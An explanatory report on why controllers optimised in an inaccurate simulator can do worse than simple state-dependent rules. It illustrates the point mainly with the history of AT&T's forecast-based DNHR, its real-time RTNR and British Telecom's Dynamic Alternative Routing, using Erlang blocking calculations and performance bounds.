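# Why controllers tuned to an inaccurate simulator can do worse than simple adaptive rules

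## What does it mean to tune a controller to a simulator that is wrong?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions, as a thermostat uses a room's temperature to decide whether to switch the heating on or off. For more complicated systems, engineers seldom test candidate rules on the system itself, where a trial may be slow, expensive or dangerous. They build a simulator, meaning any model that predicts the results of actions, and keep the rule that scores best in it. No simulator matches its system exactly, so a rule tuned to one can perform worse in use than the simulator predicted. Sometimes it does worse than a short hand-written rule that only reacts to current conditions.

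Suppose a telephone company's computer uses yesterday's forecast of long-distance calls between every pair of cities to plan, for each hour of today, which detours calls should take when the direct line is full. At ten in the morning, a television phone-in vote overloads the lines around one city. *Call routing in telephone networks* (Gibbens and Turner, 1997) lists such sudden overloads among the hazards of running a network. The plan keeps sending detoured calls through that city until the hour ends. A cruder rule would check which lines have room at that moment and use one of them. In 1991, AT&T began replacing forecast-based tables with a rule of this kind, which Ash, Chen and colleagues patented in *Real-time network routing* (1992).

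### Links, circuits and blocking

A link joins two telephone exchanges and consists of circuits, each of which carries one call at a time. A call from A to B takes the direct link if that link has a free circuit. Otherwise, the call may go through a third exchange, C, occupying one circuit from A to C and another from C to B until it ends. Trangmoe points out in *A Comparative Study of Dynamic Routing in Circuit-Switched Networks* that when every pair of exchanges in a network of N is linked, each pair has N − 2 such detours. A network of 60 exchanges, roughly the number of cities in British Telecom's main network in 1996, would have 58 detours per pair and 1,770 links.

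When no permitted route has a free circuit, the network refuses the call. The fraction of calls refused is called the blocking, and most of telephone routing aims to keep it low. Detours help only up to a point, because each uses twice the capacity of a direct call. Gibbens and Turner note that a heavily loaded network in which most calls go indirectly can carry only half as many calls in total.

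For one link on its own there is an exact formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang worked out in 1917. If v calls start per minute on average, and last a minute on average, then a link with C circuits refuses the fraction

E(v, C) = (v^C / C!) ÷ (1 + v + v²/2! + … + v^C/C!).

With ten circuits and five calls a minute, the formula predicts that 1.8 per cent of calls will be blocked, meaning the caller hears the engaged tone. It is already a small simulator, since it predicts this before anyone has laid a cable.

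### Policies, scores and simulators

A policy, which this report also calls a controller, is a rule that maps observations to actions. The state is a description of the system at one moment, complete enough that knowing more about the past would not improve predictions of the future. In the telephone network, it could be the number of calls in progress on every route. A policy can often observe only part of the state. For example, an exchange can count the free circuits on its own links but needs a message from elsewhere to learn about the others.

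The reward is a number that records how well things went at each step, for instance one point for every call connected. A policy's score is the total reward to expect from following it, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Control theorists use the same set-up, but they call the environment the "plant" and minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

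A simulator takes a state and an action and returns the next state, or the probabilities of several possible next states. Engineers may write it by hand, fit it to recorded data, or train a neural network as the simulator. A simulator can have very few parameters. *Metastability in Loss Networks with Dynamic Alternative Routing* (2020) describes a telephone network with three: the number of stations N, the capacity K of each link, and the rate λ at which calls arrive at each link. If a call arrives at a full link, the network tries one detour through a randomly chosen station, and the call is lost if that fails.

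There are two main ways to get a policy from a simulator. Planning by optimisation uses the model to compute the actions or policy with the highest predicted score. Reinforcement learning produces a learned policy by trial and error. An algorithm runs a policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy towards actions that were followed by more reward. The trials can take place in the real system, but they often number in the millions, so much reinforcement learning happens in simulation.

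Every policy therefore has two scores, J_sim(π) in the simulator and J_real(π) in the real system, and a search run entirely in simulation can use only J_sim. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) call the policy that scores best in such a search the simulator-optimal policy, which need not be optimal in any other system.

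### Wrong numbers, missing effects and wrong goals

A simulator is misspecified when it differs from the real system, whether in its parameters or in which features of the system it represents.

Parameter error is the simpler case, in which the simulator has the right form but contains a wrong number. Suppose the forecast for the ten-circuit link was five calls a minute and seven arrive. Erlang's formula still holds, but blocking is 7.9 per cent instead of the 1.8 per cent the planner expected, so a 40 per cent increase in calls has more than quadrupled the blocking rate. Telephone companies knew this problem well, and *Servicing and Real-Time Control of Networks With Dynamic Routing* describes how forecast errors and daily variation in load left networks with idle reserve capacity. In robotics, the troublesome parameters are physical ones such as friction, mass and inertia. Aljalbout, Xing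 and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that some of these are hard to measure and change over time, and that a policy tuned to the wrong values may overshoot or undershoot its target.

A simulator has a structural error when it leaves something out, or gives it the wrong form, so that no choice of parameter values can correct it. For example, people who hear an engaged tone tend to dial again, but the three-number network leaves out redialling. An engineer could raise λ until the model reproduced the blocking on a particular day, but the same λ would be too low on a busier day, because the number of redials depends on the blocking itself. Testing a simulator under conditions it wasn't fitted to is therefore a practical way to tell structural errors from parameter errors. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing a fitted simulator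 at speeds, loads and contact points outside the fitting data, since calibration can repair only parameter errors.

In the monograph's example, robots open drawers in office kitchens, but at one site they grip the handle correctly and then stall. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot opens the drawer easily. They then pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. Once they add both to the simulator, the strengths of the damper and catch become parameters to measure like any others. Whether an error counts as structural therefore depends on which parameters the simulator has. Parikh and colleagues study a subtler case, in which a retailer fits a model of demand to past sales and uses it to compute each store's orders. Their simulator averages out a hidden influence on demand and keeps its response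 tables fixed over time. It may be accurate when calibrated, but it cannot represent later drift in that influence.

A simulator can leave out part of the real environment without making the controller worse. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, imagine an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator without the static copies the scene poorly but is still perfect for control, because every policy earns the same score in both. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, give a precise condition: the best policy in simulation is also best in reality if, in every state, the action with the highest long-run value is the same in both. The values themselves may be wrong as long as the same action has the highest value.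 Inaccuracy alone therefore never fully explains a failure, because the inaccuracy also has to change the choice of action.

A wrongly stated reward is a different fault from an inaccurate prediction. If a telephone company also wants emergency calls to go first but awards one point per connected call, even a simulator that predicted every call perfectly would lead to the wrong policy. *Physical AI* describes a simulation that credits a robot with success once it has pushed a part in to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Anand and colleagues treat the two faults together by counting the simulated reward among the simulator's parameters. Dann and colleagues take the reward as known and fixed through most of their analysis, so only the predicted behaviour of the system can be wrong. Separating the faults is more useful here because they need different remedies.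 More measurement of the real system improves predictions but does not correct a wrongly stated reward.

### What differs when a simple rule wins

In accounts of simple rules beating elaborate controllers, the two usually differ in at least three ways, though people often describe the contest as one between the clever and the crude. First, an optimiser may have found the policy, or a person may have written it. Second, the decisions may be made at a central computer or locally, at each switch or machine. Third, the controllers may use different information. Forecast-based control computes its actions in advance from predicted conditions, while state-dependent control uses conditions measured at the moment of decision.

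These can vary independently, as a few cases show:

| Controller | Origin | Place of decision | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone routing tables computed for each hour of the day | Optimised | Central | Forecast |
| "Take the detour with the most free circuits" | Hand-written | Local | Current state |
| A walking robot's learned policy | Optimised | Local | Current state |
| An engineer's rush-hour timetable for a city's traffic lights | Hand-written | Central | Forecast |
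| A dispatch computer that re-solves a whole power grid from live readings | Optimised | Central | Current state |

Trangmoe sorts telephone routing schemes into four combinations, by where decisions are made and what information they use. Nobody had built one of the four, a decentralised scheme that ran on forecasts, because every switch would have needed the computing power to plan for the entire network. According to the RFC Editor's *Overview and Principles of Internet TE* (2024), a reference document on traffic engineering (TE), calculations done in advance can search extensively through possible plans, whereas those that must keep up with a changing network have to be relatively simple and fast. Heavy optimisation therefore tends to be done with forecasts and on central computers. In the same document, working systems are expected to mix the types, for example by computing paths ahead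 of time from planned demand and then modifying them as the load varies.

In 1991 AT&T replaced optimised, central, forecast-based tables with a hand-written rule that the switches applied to current conditions. This changed three things at once, so better results afterwards would not show which change was responsible. Finding out would require changing them one at a time. One test would be to give the simple rule hour-old counts of free circuits. If its advantage disappeared, that advantage came from fresh information rather than simplicity. Another would be to give the optimiser live measurements and have it solve the problem again every minute.

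This matters most for learned policies, which normally respond to the current state already. The walking robot reads its joint angles many times a second, so it cannot fail as the hourly telephone plan does, by carrying out a decision made before the trouble began. When an inaccurate simulator causes the robot to fail, its measurements may be current but its response to them wrong, because training fitted that response to a system that behaves differently. Evidence against forecasts is therefore only indirect evidence against reinforcement learning.

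### A weak claim and a strong one

Two claims about misspecified simulators sound similar but need different evidence. The weak claim is that a policy π does worse in reality than in its simulator: J_real(π) < J_sim(π). The strong claim is that π does worse in reality than a simple rule σ would: J_real(π) < J_real(σ).

In an invented example, an optimised routing policy blocks 2 per cent of calls in simulation and 5 per cent in the real network, so the weak claim is true. If the simple rule would have blocked 8 per cent of the real calls, the company was still right to optimise. If it would have blocked 4 per cent, the strong claim is true as well. The strong claim can also be true without the weak one. The optimised policy might block 2 per cent of calls both in simulation and in the real network, while the simple rule blocks 3 per cent in simulation but would have blocked only 1 per cent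 in the real network.

The weak claim is easier to establish, and robotics researchers largely take it for granted as a risk. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference between a policy's scores in the two, which many others call the sim-to-real gap. They state the goal of transfer as making the performance gap small. Taken literally, that goal is odd, because a routing policy that refused every call would have a gap of zero. A policy can have a small gap, meaning that the simulator predicted its score well, and still perform badly.

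The strong claim needs a comparison that takes the form of regret, which *Reinforcement Learning* describes as the difference in expected reward between the policy in use and a reference policy. The size of the regret depends heavily on the reference. Parikh and colleagues use the best fixed policy over the whole period, which is a far more demanding standard than a quickly written rule. A field report that an optimised controller "underperformed" usually supports only the weak claim, unless someone also ran the simple rule under the same conditions.

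The strong claim holds only if the simulator usually ranks the two policies in the wrong order. If the simple rule was among the candidates, the optimiser chose another policy because it scored at least as well in simulation. An error that affects every policy equally cannot reverse the ranking. For example, if the simulator omits a fault that blocks 3 per cent of calls whatever the routing, all the scores are too good, but the best policy is still the best. To reverse the ranking, the simulator's error must favour the optimised policy over the simple rule by more than the optimised policy's lead in simulation. Optimisation tends to bring this about, and why it does is a separate mathematical question.

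The exception is when the simple rule was not among the candidates. A planner that can choose only between fixed hourly tables cannot choose the rule "use whichever detour is free now", however good its model is. Calls arrive at random, so even a perfect forecast of the average load doesn't show which circuits are busy at 10:14. Hourly tables can therefore do worse than the state-dependent rule even when the simulator has no errors.

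## What happened when AT&T stopped routing calls by forecast?

In 1991, AT&T began replacing the routing tables of Dynamic Nonhierarchical Routing (DNHR) with Real-Time Network Routing (RTNR), which picked a detour for each call according to which circuits were free when the call came in. According to AT&T's own papers and patent, DNHR was a clear improvement on the network before it, and RTNR was not all that simple. The change was therefore not a clear case of a simple rule beating a large optimiser.

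### How the forecast-based tables worked

Before DNHR, American long-distance calls followed a fixed hierarchy of switches, the machines that connect calls at each exchange. If the direct link was full, a call went up to a regional centre and down again on the other side, along the same few paths at every hour. In a 28-city model described in two 1981 papers in AT&T's research journal, the Bell System Technical Journal, calls from San Diego to Birmingham, Alabama, had to detour through San Bernardino, California, and Rockdale, Georgia, although detours through Phoenix or Montgomery were more direct.

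The hierarchy also left circuits idle. Business calls peak in the morning and afternoon and residential calls in the evening, and time zones spread each peak out further. To measure the waste, Ash, Cardwell and Murray, in the first of the two papers, planned the 28-city network once for the whole day and then separately for each of 17 hours. They attributed about 20 per cent of the network's cost to load moving around during the day. Freeing calls from the hierarchy's paths raised the possible saving to 25 per cent.

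To get this saving, DNHR changed the detours by time of day. In the journal's example, calls from San Diego to White Plains, New York, tried the direct link first, then a detour through Albany in the morning or Phoenix in the afternoon. Ash and colleagues' patent for RTNR describes the working network, where each switch stored an ordered list of up to 14 routes to every other switch and had 16 sets of these lists for different hours and days. The switch tried the routes in order. If the middle switch of a detour had no free circuit for the second link, it sent a message back and the first switch tried the next route, a process engineers call crankback.

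A program on a central computer wrote the lists in advance. It started from a forecast of the load between every pair of cities in each of several hours, and then went round a loop:

1. It generated direct and two-link routes for every pair of cities and arranged them in candidate lists.
2. It shared out the forecast traffic among the lists at the lowest cost.
3. It worked out how many circuits each link would need.
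4. It recalculated the cost and expected blocking of each link, and began again unless the total cost had stopped falling.

In tests on ten cities the loop usually settled after about five rounds. Its second step was a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the cost and all the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. One version chooses r and a to minimise

Σ M(i) · a(i), summed over all links i,

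subject to two conditions:

Σ p(i,j,k,h) · r(j,k,h) ≤ a(i), for every link i and hour h, summed over lists j and pairs k;

Σ r(j,k,h) ÷ (1 − g(j,k,h)) = R(k,h), for every pair k and hour h, summed over lists j.

Here r(j,k,h) is the traffic that list j carries for pair k in hour h, and p(i,j,k,h) is the proportion of it that crosses link i. The capacity a(i) is the most traffic that link i must carry in any hour, and M(i) is the cost of adding one unit of capacity to that link. The fraction of calls that fail on every route in the list is g(j,k,h). The forecast is R(k,h), the load that callers are expected to offer.

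Because a link's cost depends only on its busiest hour, the program could sometimes save money by moving calls to more expensive links. In one of the journal's examples, calls from A to D can go through B, over two links that each cost 10 per unit of traffic, or through C, over two links that each cost 60. Moving five units from the cheap links to the expensive ones in the first hour saves 100, because the cheap links peak in that hour and can now be smaller, while the links through C already need the capacity for a later peak. This saves money only if the links through C are actually quiet in the first hour.

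For 30 cities and 16 hours of load, the hierarchical network would cost $137.9 million and the DNHR network $115.5 million, or 16.2 per cent less. A more elaborate version, which used random numbers to split calls among the routes, would have saved 16.7 per cent. Ash, Cardwell and Murray judged the extra half point not worth the trouble and recommended the plain ordered list. The switches therefore followed a very simple rule, and the computer that wrote the lists handled nearly all the complexity. According to Trangmoe, AT&T finished converting its network in 1987.

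Accounts differ on how often the lists changed. Trangmoe writes that the central computer sent out new ones every hour. AT&T's account, by Ash and colleagues, describes switches that held 16 sets of lists for different periods and received revised sets about once a week. AT&T's account is more reliable, and it fits the 1981 plan, which called for revisions every one to four weeks. Forecasts set the normal routes, but DNHR also had some live supervision. At least every five minutes, each switch reported its occupied circuits, faults and call loads to a central network management system, which could make coarse corrections for overloads and breakdowns. Trangmoe's remark that DNHR made no provision for unexpected behaviour is therefore too strong.

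### What a wrong forecast cost

The design paper calculated its savings on the assumption that planners know every load exactly. In its companion in the same issue, *Servicing and Real-Time Control of Networks With Dynamic Routing*, Ash, Kafker and Krishnan dropped that assumption and examined the spare circuits needed to cover forecast errors and daily variation.

They are needed when load varies from day to day, even if the forecast average is right, because blocking rises faster than load. If the ten-circuit link receives three calls a minute on half the days and seven on the other half, then by Erlang's formula it blocks 0.08 per cent of calls on the quiet days and 7.9 per cent on the busy ones, or 5.5 per cent of all calls. At a steady five calls a minute, the same average, it would block 1.8 per cent.

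In the Bell System Technical Journal, Ash, Kafker and Krishnan reported a simulation of ten years of planning for the 28 cities, run to see what forecast errors would do. Forecast loads grew by 5 per cent a year, and the actual load between each pair of cities varied around its forecast with a standard deviation of 15 per cent. In each simulated year, planners added the circuits needed for the forecast load, then made emergency additions where the actual load was too high. They seldom or never removed circuits, so forecasts that were too high left spare capacity.

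The researchers concluded that spare capacity of 7 to 10 per cent would suit forecast errors of this size. Emergency additions were 1 to 4 per cent of all circuits each year, compared with an estimated 10 per cent in the hierarchical network of the time. In this simulation, a wrong forecast mostly cost the company money for spare circuits, and callers noticed little because the company had bought enough of them.

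Spare capacity is useful only if calls can reach it, and a fixed list of routes may not lead to it. The researchers therefore kept DNHR's optimised lists but added extra detours, which a call could try only if its whole list had failed and the links on the detour had more than a set number of circuits free. Simulated blocking fell from 0.249 per cent to 0.058 per cent, with almost no extra work for the switches. With the Newark switch out of action, it fell from 0.82 per cent to 0.10 per cent, not counting calls to Newark itself. In that case, however, blocking between Albany and White Plains rose from 8.2 to 8.9 per cent, because those calls normally detoured through Newark and other cities' calls now competed for their direct link.

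This test came much closer than the 1991 change to altering one thing at a time. The forecast, the optimiser and its lists stayed the same, and letting calls use whatever circuits were free at the time removed about three-quarters of the blocking. The test still changed two things, because calls had extra routes and the routing used extra information.

### How RTNR routes a call

RTNR dropped the prepared lists altogether. Ash and colleagues illustrate it with a network of eight cities, in which a call from Dallas to San Francisco goes through these steps:

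1. Dallas looks for a free circuit on the direct link and uses it if there is one.
2. If there is none, Dallas asks San Francisco which of its incoming links have room. The question and answer travel over a separate signalling network.
3. Dallas compares the answer with its own outgoing links. Any city that appears on both sides could be the middle of a detour.
4. Dallas leaves out cities that engineers have ruled out for this pair, because speech may sound poor over very long detours.
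5. Dallas chooses one of the remaining cities, starting its search just past the one it used last, so that calls spread out.

Each side's answer is a string of ones and zeros with one digit per city, and a computer can compare two such strings very quickly. For a network of 256 switches, a string takes up 32 bytes. In the patent's example the strings look like this:

| | Chicago | Atlanta | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles | New York | Denver | Dallas |
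|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room from Dallas | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room to San Francisco | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room on both, and permitted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

New York drops out because of its distance, and the call goes through Phoenix or Denver.

A set of thresholds determines whether a link "has room". Normally, a link is lightly loaded if more than 5 per cent of its circuits are free, heavily loaded if fewer are free, and busy if none are. Once a minute, each switch checks whether it has blocked more than a target share, such as 1 per cent, of its calls to each other switch. If it has, it reserves the last free circuits on its link to that switch and raises the other thresholds by the number reserved. In the patent's sample values, the reserve is 5 per cent of the link's circuits when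 blocking is between 1 and 5 per cent, and 10 per cent when blocking is between 5 and 15 per cent. It rises to 20 per cent when more than half the calls are blocked, but never exceeds 40 circuits.

Suppose that the link from Dallas to Denver has 200 circuits, of which 15 are free. The state of the link then depends on how callers between those two cities have been faring:

| Dallas–Denver calls blocked in the last minute | Reserved | Heavily loaded | Lightly loaded | State with 15 free |
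|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | – | 1–10 free | 11 or more free | Lightly loaded |
| 3% | 1–10 free | 11–20 free | 21 or more free | Heavily loaded |
| 8% | 1–20 free | 21–30 free | 31 or more free | Reserved |

Any call may detour over lightly loaded links, so in the top row the San Francisco call can go through Denver. A call may detour over a heavily loaded link only if its pair of cities has been missing its own blocking target. So at 3 per cent the call goes through Phoenix. It could go through Denver only if Phoenix had no room and calls from Dallas to San Francisco had also been failing too often. A call may detour over a reserved link only if its two cities have no direct link. Dallas and San Francisco have one, so at 8 per cent the same 15 circuits are closed to the call. Keeping them free for direct calls between Dallas and Denver is called trunk reservation, which has its own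 theory.

RTNR can therefore block a call even when free circuits could carry it. In one of the patent's examples, the network lets a call from Phoenix to Chicago use a reserved link between Dallas and Chicago because Phoenix and Chicago have no direct link. In another, the direct link from Denver to Chicago is full, and the network blocks a call between those cities because pairs with a direct link may not use that same reserved link.

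Even RTNR forecasts a little. In one variant, a switch sets its thresholds from an estimate of the load in the coming minute:

new estimate = 0.6 × old estimate + 0.4 × calls in progress × attempts ÷ (attempts − blocked calls)

The last factor allows for callers who failed to get through. If the old estimate is 100, 90 calls are in progress, and 5 of the last 50 attempts were blocked, the new estimate is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 × 50/45 = 100. The switch then adds a margin, typically 10 per cent. The calculation covers about the next minute, whereas DNHR's lists had to last a week.

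### AT&T's reasons for the change

In their patent, Ash and colleagues write that DNHR gave a substantial gain in capacity over the hierarchy but that its performance was still far from optimum. Under heavy load, calls tried one detour after another, and each crankback message took processing time and delayed the connection. Keeping the lists near their best required many measurements, a lot of data processing and careful supervision. When a switch failed or a natural disaster struck, AT&T needed knowledgeable staff to change the routes quickly. Each switch had to store many tables. Letting voice calls overflow onto circuits meant for data also risked a sharp rise in blocked data calls.

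Only some of these complaints concern forecasts. Staff are needed in an emergency because routes are planned in advance, which presumably also explains part of the lost performance. Even with perfect forecasts, the stored tables, the crankback messages and the trouble with data calls would have remained.

AT&T also wanted to support several classes of service, move towards a network that heals itself after failures, and simplify operations, according to *Real-time network routing in the AT&T network* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 1992). To handle different classes of service, the RTNR switch described in the patent keeps separate strings for voice and data, reserves circuits for whichever service is falling short, and can have a lower blocking target for international calls because they earn more.

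The change also removed some operational work. Gerald Ash, who is listed first on the patent and both of the 1981 papers, wrote in *Traffic Engineering & QoS Methods for IP-, ATM-, & TDM-Based Multiservice Networks* (2001) that recalculating and distributing the tables of a forecast-based network could involve millions of records. A network that works out each route as the call arrives can discard the route afterwards. It also needs fewer circuits added at short notice, because it automatically sends calls wherever there is capacity. AT&T could have wanted these labour savings even if RTNR had blocked as many calls as DNHR.

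AT&T appears to have blocked far fewer calls. Ash and colleagues simulated a network of 103 switches under enough load that DNHR blocked 2 per cent of calls, even with its network management system running. Under the same load, RTNR blocked less than 0.5 per cent. RTNR also did better at higher loads and reduced blocking much faster after a transmission failure. The gain was similar in size to the one in the 1981 test, in which DNHR's calls gained access to idle circuits, though the networks and loads differed.

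In the simulations, RTNR also worked better with six load states than with fewer. Having three grades of "lightly loaded" spread calls more evenly, so fewer links became heavily loaded.

All these figures come from a simulator, so the limits of simulators apply to them too. When *State-Dependent Routing on Symmetric Loss Networks with Trunk Reservations* appeared in 1990, RTNR was still only a proposal for AT&T's network. In *An analytical model for adaptive routing networks* (1993), Ash and Huang noted that all analysis of RTNR until then had used simulation models. The patent left it to field experience and further simulation to determine whether RTNR would still need special controls when too many calls converged on one switch. Lee and colleagues later presented RTNR's performance on peak days, in unexpected overloads and during failures. But a good record in service would show only that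 RTNR worked well, not that it worked better than DNHR. To compare the two, AT&T would have had to run both under the same calls, and only a simulator can replay a day's calls exactly.

### A rule that knows less than RTNR

Besides time-dependent methods such as DNHR and state-dependent methods such as RTNR, Ash describes event-dependent methods, in which a switch adjusts its routing based only on whether its own calls get through. In Ash's example, "success to the top", the switch tries the direct route and then the detour that worked last time. If that detour fails, the switch tries others at random until one succeeds, and stores that one for the next call. The switches exchange no load reports. British Telecom's Dynamic Alternative Routing is closely related.

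Ash compared success to the top with state-dependent methods on a model of a national network with 135 switches, carrying eight kinds of voice and ISDN (digital telephone) traffic and three kinds of data traffic. The tests were a 30 per cent overload everywhere, a sixfold overload at one switch, and the failure of a single link. In a network where at least 90 per cent of the pairs of switches had a direct link, the methods performed about equally well. In a sparser network, where only 10 to 20 per cent of pairs had one and calls could cross several links, success to the top did somewhat better. Knowing the state of the links reduced the cost of building the network only slightly.

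The age of the reports also mattered. One state-dependent method received the state of every link every ten seconds, while another checked link states for each call, as RTNR does. The first did somewhat worse in the sparse network, and Ash attributes this to ten-second-old information that sent some calls the wrong way. A likely mechanism is that several switches read the same report of a quiet link and all send calls there, filling it before the next report arrives.

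The RTNR patent describes a milder form of this problem. Querying the far switch about its links delays the call a little, so Ash and colleagues offer a variant in which the originating switch uses the response to its last query and requests a new one for the next call. They say this variant needs crankback because a call routed on older information is more likely to reach a full link.

Success to the top is a much simpler rule than RTNR, and its results are good evidence that a switch can do well with little information. They are weaker evidence about forecasting, because Ash's comparison included no time-dependent method. The rule also benefited from keeping circuits back for direct calls during congestion, as the other methods did, and from being able to try many detours before it gave up on a call. It also helped that a planning program had sized the network's links to suit the rule,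 as it had for each of the other methods.

### What the episode is evidence for

DNHR's program solved a planning problem using forecast loads. It did not try out routes and adjust to the results, in simulation or anywhere else, so this history is not a failure of reinforcement learning. Trial-and-error learning appears among the alternatives to DNHR. One of the 1981 papers in the Bell System Technical Journal discusses "learning automata", which become more likely to choose a route each time a call succeeds on it. In simulations of simplified networks, they had performed better than fixed hierarchical routing. AT&T's researchers listed them as an alternative under study but preferred their own method as more practical for large networks. Ash also describes success to the top as a learning method. Such rules learn from live calls, so they do not depend on an accurate simulator.

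RTNR needed less central machinery than DNHR but a more complicated rule at each switch, so the change was not simply a case of simplicity beating optimisation. A DNHR switch went down a list, while an RTNR switch sent queries, compared strings, tracked several load states and reset its thresholds every minute.

DNHR and RTNR differed most clearly in the age of their information. DNHR's normal routes came from lists revised about once a week, whereas RTNR used information that was one exchange of messages old. The 1981 test with the extra detours also supports the view that this difference mattered, since it removed most of the blocking while leaving the optimiser's lists in place. AT&T's experience is fairly good evidence for acting on the current state instead of a forecast, at least where the state is easy to measure and a decision takes effect at once. It is weaker evidence for simple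 rules over optimised ones. The best support for simplicity comes from success to the top, which was compared only with other rules that reacted to the current state.

An optimiser can also work from fresh measurements. Bell Northern Research, a Canadian laboratory, tried something close to this before 1981. A central computer recalculated the routes every two seconds from the state of every circuit, and the system ran for four months on nine switches in Toronto. According to the Bell System Technical Journal, an analysis of actual calls found that service during overloads was better and more even than under the fixed hierarchy. The analysis did not compare the system with a simple rule that had the same information.

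The 1991 change removed forecasts from the choice of route, which could wait until a call came in, but not from decisions about what to build. Ash still recommends forecasting several years ahead to decide how much capacity to install and where, because most new capacity takes months or more to plan.

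## How can a rule that knows almost nothing come close to the best possible?

In 1996, British Telecom began to route calls between about 60 British cities by a rule that uses no forecast and no regular reports from other switches. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and British Telecom had devised it in the 1980s and named it Dynamic Alternative Routing (DAR). Gibbens, Kelly and Key (1988), in *Dynamic Alternative Routing*, give the steps, here for a call from city A to city B:

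1. If the direct link has a free circuit, the call takes it.
2. If not, A tries one detour, through the intermediate city it currently has on record for calls to B. Both links of the detour must have more than a small reserved number of circuits free.
3. If the detour works, that city stays on record.
4. If the detour fails, the network refuses the call, and A picks a new intermediate city at random for the next call that needs one.

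In a network of 60 cities, A therefore stores 59 names, one for each destination, whereas a switch under AT&T's DNHR stored up to 14 routes per destination in 16 versions. DAR gives up on a call after one failed detour and changes the route only for later callers, while success to the top, the related rule that Ash tested, keeps trying detours until the call gets through. Kelly adds in his 1996 lecture, *Modelling communication networks, present and future*, that engineers found it simpler to work through the cities in a fixed shuffled order than to pick at random. Either way, the only information DAR uses to change a route is that a call has just failed.

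### How failed calls divide the traffic

DAR never measures how busy a detour is, yet it sends most of the overflow over the quietest detours. The reason is a matter of counting. Let p(C) be the long-run share of A's overflow calls to B that try the detour through city C, and let q(C) be the fraction of those calls that fail. Each spell of using C begins when A picks C and ends with exactly one failed call. The number of failures through C therefore equals the number of times A picked C, and random picking chooses every city equally often in the long run. So for any two intermediate cities C and D,

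p(C) × q(C) = p(D) × q(D).

Each detour's share is inversely proportional to its blocking. Kelly points out that this is exact, and it needs no estimate of the traffic.

Suppose there are three detours, which block 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the calls that try them. Spells on them last 50, 20 and 10 calls on average, so they receive 62.5, 25 and 12.5 per cent of the overflow. As a result, 3.75 per cent of overflow calls fail, compared with 5.7 per cent if A shared them out equally. If a cable break then blocks every call on the best detour, each spell there lasts a single call, and its share drops to about 3 per cent. The detour still receives some calls because A keeps no record of the break and continues to pick that city from time to time.

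Having the same number of failures on every detour does not minimize the total. If the three percentages stayed fixed whatever A did, A should send every call over the first detour and lose only 2 per cent. In practice, blocking on a detour rises as more calls use it, so finding the ideal division requires knowing how fast it rises on each one. DAR doesn't use that information, so it loses a few more calls than the ideal division would.

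Finding the ideal division also takes a large calculation. If traffic is treated as steady flows between ordered pairs of cities, a network of 60 cities has about 209,000 unknowns, one for each direct route and each two-link detour. Kelly describes the network under DAR as a distributed computer that runs a randomised search on a version of this problem that includes chance. In this description, the links' occupancy levels and the stored names are the parallel processors.

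### Limits that apply to every routing scheme

The best possible scheme is usually too hard to compute for a large network. DAR can instead be judged against two limits, given by Gibbens and colleagues, that no scheme can beat, even one that reroutes calls in progress.

One limit treats calls as a steady fluid. If A(i,j) is the load that callers offer between cities i and j, and C(i,j) is the number of circuits on their direct link, the most traffic the network could carry is the maximum of

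Σ [x(i,j) + Σ x(i,k,j)], summed over all pairs i, j and intermediate cities k,

subject to two conditions for every pair:

x(i,j) + Σ x(i,k,j) ≤ A(i,j);

x(i,j) + Σ [x(i,j,k) + x(j,i,k)] ≤ C(i,j).

Here x(i,j) is the direct flow and x(i,k,j) is the flow that detours through k. The flow for each pair cannot exceed the traffic callers offer, and the flow on each link, including other pairs' detours, cannot exceed the number of circuits on that link. This maximum-flow bound holds for any pattern of arrivals and call lengths.

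The Erlang bound also accounts for chance. For any group of cities, a call between the group and the rest of the network must use at least one of the circuits connecting the two. The network therefore cannot block a smaller share of these calls than a single link made of all those circuits would, and Erlang's formula gives the blocking on that link. A small linear program combines the results for all possible groups.

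In one example, three cities have ten circuits between each pair, and callers offer an average load of 14 calls between A and B, 5 between A and C, and 5 between B and C. If calls flowed steadily like a fluid, all 24 would fit, with ten of the A–B calls going direct and four going through C, so the maximum-flow bound on loss is zero. But the 19 calls to or from A share only 20 circuits, and Erlang's formula gives 13.4 per cent blocking for a single link of that size and load. Combining the limits for all three cities shows that any scheme must lose at least 10.6 per cent of all calls. Without detours, the network would lose 22.8 per cent. An optimiser, however good its forecasts, could therefore improve on a scheme that lost 12 per cent by at most 1.4 percentage points.

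### How close DAR comes

Kelly cites a proof by Hunt and Laws for networks in which every link has the same load and capacity. It shows that if calls cannot change route once they have started, simple alternative routing with trunk reservation approaches the lowest possible loss as the number of cities grows. Kelly's paper *Bounds on the Performance of Dynamic Routing Schemes for Highly Connected Networks* develops a more general bound, which simple rules of this kind may approach when the network is large and has many links. When dozens of detours are available, there are nearly always some with room, so knowing exactly which is the emptiest helps little.

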